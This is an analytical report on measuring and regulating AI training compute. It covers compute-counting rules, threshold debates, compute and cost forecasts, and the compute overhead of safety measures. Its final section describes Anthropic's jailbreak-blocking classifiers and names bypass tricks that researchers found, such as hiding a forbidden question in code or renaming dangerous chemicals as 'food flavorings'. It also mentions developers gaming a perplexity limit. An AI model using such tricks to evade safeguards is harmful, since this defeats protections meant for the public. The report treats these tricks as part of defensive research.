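In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student model on the output of a larger teacher. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should count all the compute it uses to produce the final system, including the teacher's. They supported the Commission's draft guidelines on this point, but the final version excludes the teacher's training compute.

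The industry's proposal is narrower. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, counts only models that a developer has trained together, at least in part. Casper and colleagues say this would let a developer leave the teacher model out of the count.

A hypothetical example shows how far the rules diverge. A developer trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text.

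| Rule | What it counts | Total for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The student's training | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission | The student's training and the teacher's writing | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything, including the teacher's training | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The Commission's exclusion helps a developer less if the student is trained on a lot of text from its teacher. If the teacher had generated all 10 trillion tokens, that alone would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP and put the student over the threshold.

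Counting the teacher's compute toward every student also has a drawback, because even a tiny student that runs on a phone would be assigned the full 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and count as a systemic risk. Excluding the teacher's compute is reasonable if the law covers the teacher separately, as it does when the developer sells access to it in the EU. The law could still miss a powerful teacher that is used only inside the company. The Commission partly closes this gap by treating a model as on the market if a company relies on it internally to provide an essential part of a service.

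Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind reused models that are openly available, because everyone can already build on them. They suggest an exception for models that the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero.

Casper and colleagues would also include much of the discarded work that both the Forum and the Commission leave out. If V3's whole development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, the range Cottier and colleagues found, its total would be between 4.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody outside DeepSeek could say whether that exceeds the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A broad rule is harder to evade but harder to apply, so Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that a regulator could audit. They would also add a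 separate threshold for cost, which is easier to check when a developer buys services from another company.

The two approaches treat safety work differently. Casper and colleagues would exempt anything a developer does only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission exempts evaluations but counts every operation that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters, including refusal training. The difference has been small so far, since all of V3's post-training took 0.2% of its chip-hours.

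### Precision and inference

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. This keeps the count simple, but developers who train in 8-bit format can reach the threshold with fewer chip-hours. The word "FLOP" is also too narrow, because chips can do some of the work with integers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that the law refer to "operations" instead.

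Compute that users spend on inference after a model's release doesn't count toward the threshold. Epoch AI criticised this in an article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, a company the law regulates. The article compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77%. Some of that gain came from letting the model write more before answering, which a threshold on training compute can't capture. Tools such as web search and a coding environment can improve results further with no extra training.

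Adding inference compute to the total wouldn't solve the problem, because users choose how much of it to use, and a model that serves more people isn't necessarily more capable. A regulator could instead require tests that use a large amount of inference compute, and use training compute only to decide which models to test first.

### The case against thresholds and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so regulators can't know which abilities will appear at a given scale. Better data and training methods let small models beat larger, older ones, and specialised models, such as those for biology, may be dangerous with far less training compute.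 She found little scientific justification for the thresholds governments had chosen. She wanted any thresholds to change over time and to be combined with other measures of risk.

One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Llama had more training data, 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, a fivefold difference. Compute is a better guide than model size here, but ranking the two models by compute still puts them in the wrong order.

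Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A regulator can use it before there is a model to test. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results of that examination should determine which precautions the developer takes.

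The EU's law mostly fits this description, since a developer can contest the presumption and the developer's own risk assessment shapes the precautions. Hooker's objections are strongest against using the threshold as a measure of danger. They matter less if it is used as a filter, provided regulators can also catch dangerous models below the threshold, as the Commission can by designating them.

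Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover the most advanced models needs a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover any model with a particular dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls as developers learn to reach that ability with less compute. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, which is at the low end of published estimates, it would be down to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, though a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer because better models exist.

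### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to cross that threshold in the following months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The first forecast implies growth of 40–90% a year from about 30 models in mid-2025.

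Fewer models have reached 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos and Gemini 4 are probably all above it, according to the estimates in the section on undisclosed models. These counts depend on how analysts treat variants of the same base model. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant in each six-month period.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is now cheap to reach. Astra's cluster could perform that many in about 28 hours. At $4 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, that much compute costs about $11 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 17 months and cancel out the increase.

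A relative threshold would avoid repeated updates. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year. That number would stay manageable for regulators, but a developer could no longer be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on the size of its competitors' training runs.

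### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and counts both integer and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses revenue of $500 million to identify large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Accountants already measure revenue, and a company can't reduce it by distilling its models. But revenue doesn't show what a company builds. Thomson Reuters earns far more than $500 million, yet it trained its model with about 0.5% of California's compute threshold. A well-funded startup could train a frontier model before it had much revenue.

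### Perplexity as another yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

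Perplexity comes directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of 7.4. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute lowers that loss by about a tenth, to 1.8, which gives a perplexity of 6.0.

Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity measures the finished model, so better algorithms and data lower it even when compute stays the same. A regulator also wouldn't have to decide whether to count a teacher model's training compute, because the student's perplexity would reflect whatever the student had learned from the teacher. The companies would need to agree on a test text that no model had seen in training, and to adjust for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

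Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, lead author of that scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer near a limit could train its model to be slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but no worse at writing code.

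Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI had already shifted from pretraining towards reinforcement learning with GPT-5 because it was cheaper.

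## Forecasting by extrapolating compute and cost trends

A compute forecast usually starts with a plot of past training runs by date, with compute on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie close to a straight line, compute has grown by about the same factor every year, and the forecaster extends the line. Any error in that factor compounds each year. The forecast also depends on which models the forecaster plots and where the line starts, and it can come true only if someone can pay for the training runs it implies.

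### The 2018 trend

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or 11.5-fold growth a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase. The fit used only about 15 models. According to the original caption, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, these were well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and for which enough information was available to estimate the compute used.

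Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked who could pay for this. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments. Compute was growing tenfold a year, but the price of an operation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Within about four years, one project would cost $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. Within five to six years, it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took. If special-purpose chips made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three to four years. Carey concluded that it had to end within 3.5 to 10 years. (His formula treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year.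 Correcting this brings the $200 billion project forward by about five months.)

Carey's dates were upper limits, and growth slowed long before them. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, used only twice as much. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have reached 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That is about 4,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

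The original slope may also have been too steep. Epoch AI now estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's figure. On that estimate, compute grew 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and doubled every 5.8 months. But a forecaster who ended the trend line at GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, would again get a doubling time of 3.5 months. With so few points, revising one estimate or choosing a different model can change the forecast by orders of magnitude.

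### Later fits and what they measure

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) repeated the analysis with more than 120 models and found a doubling time of about six months. It also identified a separate group of very large models, starting around 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. Several fits have followed, and they don't all measure the same thing.

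| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | since 2010 | 4.4-fold |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5-fold (90% range 4 to 6) |
| Total AI computing capacity worldwide | since 2022 | 3.3-fold (90% range 2.7 to 4.1) |
| New capacity added worldwide each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |

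Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Run length can't keep growing at that rate. After four years, a 100-day run would become a run of a year and a half, and a competitor could start later with better chips and finish first. If run length stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, compute growth would fall from 4.2-fold a year to about 2.7-fold.

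Both figures for world capacity come from Epoch AI. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises its January estimate of the total stock of chips, and that doubling time is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents. Nine months later, in October, Epoch AI reported the growth in new capacity alone, which was about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The January growth rate includes the 2023 surge, so it is probably too high as a guide to the next few years. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies capacity by 390, and 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by 98.

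Data centres take a long time to build, so a forecaster can compare the trend in the largest site with construction plans. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to become the largest in July, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It listed no larger site until October 2027, when a Google data centre should reach 2.0 million, followed by a Meta site with 3.7 million in January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months from July 2026, it would reach 6.5 million by January 2028, but under these plans it would double about every ten months. A company could still announce a larger site, since Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build.

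### A worked cost forecast

Suppose someone wants to know what the most expensive training run will cost in 2027. GPT-4 is a convenient starting point. Its amortised cost was about $41 million in 2023. Four years of growth give:

$41 million × 2.4⁴ ≈ $1.4 billion

$41 million × 3.5⁴ ≈ $6 billion

The lower rate comes from Cottier and colleagues, who fitted a line to the costs of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The 90% range for the growth rate is 2.0 to 2.9, and that uncertainty alone puts the 2027 cost anywhere from $660 million to $2.9 billion. When they left out models trained on Google's TPU chips, whose costs they had to estimate, growth rose to about threefold.

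The 3.5-fold annual growth in cost is Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models since 2020. It roughly agrees with two of Epoch's other trends. If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.48 times as much compute each year, costs grow about 3.4-fold a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 3.5 for the annual growth in the cost of staying at the leading edge.

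The starting year explains much of the disagreement. Training compute grew 3.5-fold a year between GNMT in September 2016 and GPT-4. Starting from Meena, a Google chatbot of January 2020, gives 5.4-fold, and starting from GPT-3 four months later gives 4.5-fold. A trend fitted to every model in the period is less erratic, but it still depends on whether the period begins during a lull. A late start keeps the data relevant to current practice but leaves fewer points, so each one affects the estimate more.

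OpenAI has since released two models that allow a rough check. Their estimated costs are based on rental prices, which are about twice amortised costs, so the comparison starts from $82 million for GPT-4.

| Model | At 2.4-fold a year | At 3.5-fold a year | Estimated rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | $460 million | $960 million | $390 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | $1.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $0.9–1.75 billion |

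The lower rate has done better so far. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long Astra's full cluster ran, and another company may have paid more for a run. The climb between these two models also wasn't steady, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also learn to get more from each operation. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If physical compute grows fourfold in a year and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute grows eightfold.

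Researchers can't measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by counting chips, so they have to infer them from results. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's result halved about every 16 months.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate is based on METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in one family share their algorithms. It then attributes the growth in time horizon that compute didn't explain to better algorithms.

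Such a calculation is fragile because a small change in the measured effect of compute can greatly change the estimate of algorithmic progress. A seven-month doubling time means the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. Suppose training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and a tenfold increase in compute triples the horizon. Effective compute must then be growing 12-fold a year, with algorithms accounting for the remaining 2.7-fold. If a tenfold increase in compute instead multiplies the horizon by 2.5, effective compute must be growing 20-fold a year and algorithms must be improving 4.5-fold, which is two-thirds more than the first estimate.

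Algorithmic progress is the least reliable part of most forecasts because it is estimated as whatever improvement the other factors don't explain. The estimate therefore includes any error in the compute figures and any gain from letting models write more before they answer. Forecasters who use a single multiplier also assume that a new method helps equally at every scale and on every task. Published estimates for language models range from about threefold a year to 60-fold, and even modest disagreements compound. Over ten years, 1.3-fold annual improvement compounds to a factor of 14, and threefold to a factor of 59,000.

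### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known attempt to turn compute trends into a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model asks how much compute it would take to train such a system, and when someone could afford that much:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

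The date is when this product reaches the requirement.

Cotra based the requirement on several comparisons with biology, the most important being with the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that she assumed a network with about 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with 10¹¹ for GPT-3, and used past scaling laws to estimate that training it would take H × 10³⁰ FLOP. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the system must wait to learn whether an action worked. It is about one second for a slot machine, but could be years for founding a company. Another comparison counted all the computation in animal brains over all of evolution.

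Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* lists Cotra's other assumptions: FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, spending on a single run rises from about $1 million towards 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit.

Ajeya Cotra's central estimate for transformative AI was in the 2050s, which now looks late to most people who study the question. In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander used a report card by John Crox to work out which steps in her forecast had failed.

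| Link | How it held up |
|---|---|
| Spending | Close to what happened |
| FLOP per dollar | Close to what happened |
| Length of training runs | Cotra left it out, and runs got longer |
| Algorithmic progress | She assumed 1.3-fold a year; Epoch's figure is 3.0-fold |
| Compute requirement | Nobody can check it yet |

Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of that gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, then assumed somewhat slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead, because image classification was by then an easy problem with few improvements left to find. Cotra had warned readers that she had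 spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecast.

A simplified version of the model shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and assumes a constant growth rate, whereas Cotra's curves level off.

| Horizon | Compute required | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10³⁰ | 2032 | 2026 |
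| One hour | 3.6 × 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| One year | 3.2 × 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |

Moving from an hour to a year multiplies the requirement by almost 9,000 but, at the faster growth rate, delays the date by only about four years. Correcting the growth rate brings the one-hour date forward by eight years. Crox got a similar date, 2030, when he put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model.

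Alexander treats this as a partial vindication, since correcting one parameter would have made the forecast very good by today's standards. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this until someone builds such a system. The corrected model's agreement with current opinion on 2030 doesn't settle it either, because both could be wrong.

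A better criticism is that Cotra's model was too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that it used single values instead of ranges for how fast algorithms improve and prices fall. With a range of 1.3 to 3.0 for algorithmic progress, the one-hour horizon would have given dates from 2031 to 2038, even without including uncertainty about the brain.

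### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to time horizons if developers could no longer increase compute at the same pace. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve because developers run experiments, which also need compute. When compute growth slows, both sources of progress slow with it:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of R&D compute

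If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, its logarithmic rate would halve, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings, which would take about four years at the old pace and more than eight at the new one.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under these projections, the model forecasts that agents would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. Higher reliability and longer tasks are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

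These delays depend on the model's strong assumption that experimental compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress, so AI systems that did research could not speed it up without more chips. This rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI faster and faster on existing hardware. The delays shrink if AI systems can find better algorithms with the same number of experiments. An appendix adds human labour to the model and reaches the same result, but only if the research workforce grows or slows in step with compute.

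The historical evidence can't test the causal claim either, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and any two steady exponential trends are proportional whether or not one causes the other. The comparison within model families is better evidence. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after correcting for how much text each model had trained on. But the comparison covers only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

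Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may already have slowed. If compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, the largest run would have reached 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The estimates for Astra, 7.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, imply growth of only 2.8- to 3.5-fold a year. These estimates assume 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit format could roughly double them, but even the higher one would then be well below the fivefold trend.

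Chip supply is another reason to expect slower growth. Astra's cluster equalled about 250,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. If the largest cluster grew fivefold a year while world capacity grew 2.5-fold, its share would double annually and reach 100% in about six years. Longer training runs could postpone that limit a little.

Electricity is harder to judge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a projection that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would be possible by 2030. He writes that it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars. The 5-gigawatt figure looks low. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity.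 At that ratio, even 20 million H100-equivalents would need 31 gigawatts, so Belfield's figure requires at least six times as much compute per watt as the New Carlisle site provides.

His cost figure is easier to believe. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, and Epoch AI found that the purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every 13 months. Four more years at that rate would bring the price of one site to about $450 billion. *Epoch AI's AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding.

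Carey's calculation also gives a limit for single runs. If Astra's run cost $1.3 billion, the middle of the estimated range, the cost of a run would reach $200 billion in 2032 if it grew 2.4-fold a year, or in 2030 if it grew 3.5-fold. As in 2018, spending could level off well before then.

### Scoring the forecasts

Recent forecasters have mainly erred by expecting too little, although most of these arguments are reasons to expect less. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasts for LEAP, a panel that regularly surveys experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public.

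| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
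| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Tasks agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd's August 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it within about three months, with a score of 38%. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was much closer, with revenue reaching the predicted level about half a year early. Todd's median revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

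He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A model's rise from 2% to 4% is more like a later rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. A test on which models do badly can therefore go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a couple of years.

Expert intuition did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who followed the trends, didn't expect this either and had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

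It is harder to say whether extrapolating inputs beat intuition, because few of the forecasts in the comparison started from compute. Todd did start from compute in his broad argument, predicting in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and better software for agents would all keep producing gains until 2028. So far they have. But he got his FrontierMath numbers by judging how fast scores would rise, which can't be derived from compute trends.

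*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, is probably the best case for the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, kept Cotra's framework but replaced her biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute required, according to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*. The group that wrote the scenario estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. That suggests compute trends work well when combined with good judgment about what the compute will achieve, but the combination makes it hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the trends.

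Todd's comparison has other limits. He chose the questions and graded his own answers. He made only five formal forecasts, of which three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low, so chance could explain much of the result. The questions also overlap, because rapid progress in reasoning models would raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. Faster progress on tests didn't make every cautious forecast wrong, since he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Most importantly, progress accelerated for 18 months, which favoured anyone who extrapolated a steep trend. Someone who did the same in 2018 would have overestimated GPT-4's training compute 4,000-fold.

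## What safety techniques cost to run

A safety technique's overhead is the extra compute it adds, as a share of the compute used without it. Overheads range from almost nothing to more than the compute used to train the model. These are engineering costs, separate from the cost of complying with safety laws.

### A classifier beside the main model

Suppose a developer runs a model with 200 billion active parameters and wants a separate classifier, a model that judges whether text is harmful, to read every token. The overhead is roughly the ratio of the two models' active parameters. For a classifier with 10 billion:

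10 billion ÷ 200 billion = 5%

This assumes that the classifier reads each token once and writes almost nothing. If it also has to read 2,000 tokens of instructions to judge a 1,000-token exchange, the overhead triples to 15%, unless the system caches the instructions. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, that adds 2.5 percentage points in compute and more in money, because written tokens are more expensive than read ones. For the same reason, a classifier that only reads may account for less than 5% of the bill.

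The ratio also leaves out memory. The classifier's parameters and its own cache of the conversation take up memory that the developer could use to serve more customers. Other costs don't depend on the ratio, such as training the classifier, paying people to attack it, reviewing what it flags, and losing customers when it blocks harmless requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built a system of this kind to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to reveal harmful information despite its safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, then trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off at any token.

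The first version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both classifiers and for the model they guarded, so the overhead would have been close to 100%. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The next version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Sonnet. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to under 5%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and added 23.7% to the cost of inference. If that overhead was proportional to model size, the classifiers had about a quarter as many active parameters as Sonnet.

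OpenAI's inference compute cost about $8.3 billion in 2025, so a 23.7% overhead would cost a company of that size nearly $2 billion a year. A company with no spare chips would instead have to serve 19% fewer requests, since 1 ÷ 1.237 is 0.81. Sharma and colleagues considered their system practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier system's overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability".

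Cunningham and colleagues also found new ways around the classifiers. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". In response, the researchers built a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question. It was harder to get around but took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

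One way is a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a large one. If the small classifier costs a third as much per token and passes on 10% of the traffic, the cost relative to running the large one on everything is:

1/3 + 10% = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, matching the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The actual saving from the cascade was a factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 the formula gives. A newer model and better software cut costs by another factor of three.

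Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations, the numbers the model produces internally as it processes text. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, an overhead of 0.0007%, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take 8 billion, an overhead of 15%. In the final system, the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which accounts for nearly all the remaining added compute.

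| System | Compute relative to the old pair | Implied overhead | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 36% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 6.6% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

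The implied overheads are approximate because they assume that the old pair in these tests added the same 23.7% as the 2025 system. The last one is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifier work would add about 5% to the cost of running a model that is a fifth as expensive.

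The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the old system's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also differed in which model the classifiers guarded and, for some systems, in the questions attackers had to get answered. Still, many more developers could use a system that is probably at least as robust and needs only 3.5% of the compute.

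Running a probe requires access to the main model's activations, so a customer or auditor who sees only text can't run one. The developer also has to train a new probe for each new model.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They used a keyword search to pick out about 8% of documents, then a small classifier to choose which of those to remove.

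Building the filter took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, mostly for larger language models to label and write the classifier's training examples. Running it on the training text took another 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The total is 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP that O'Brien and colleagues counted for training. Their count includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. Under the standard 6ND formula, which excludes these repeats, the share would be 1.2%.

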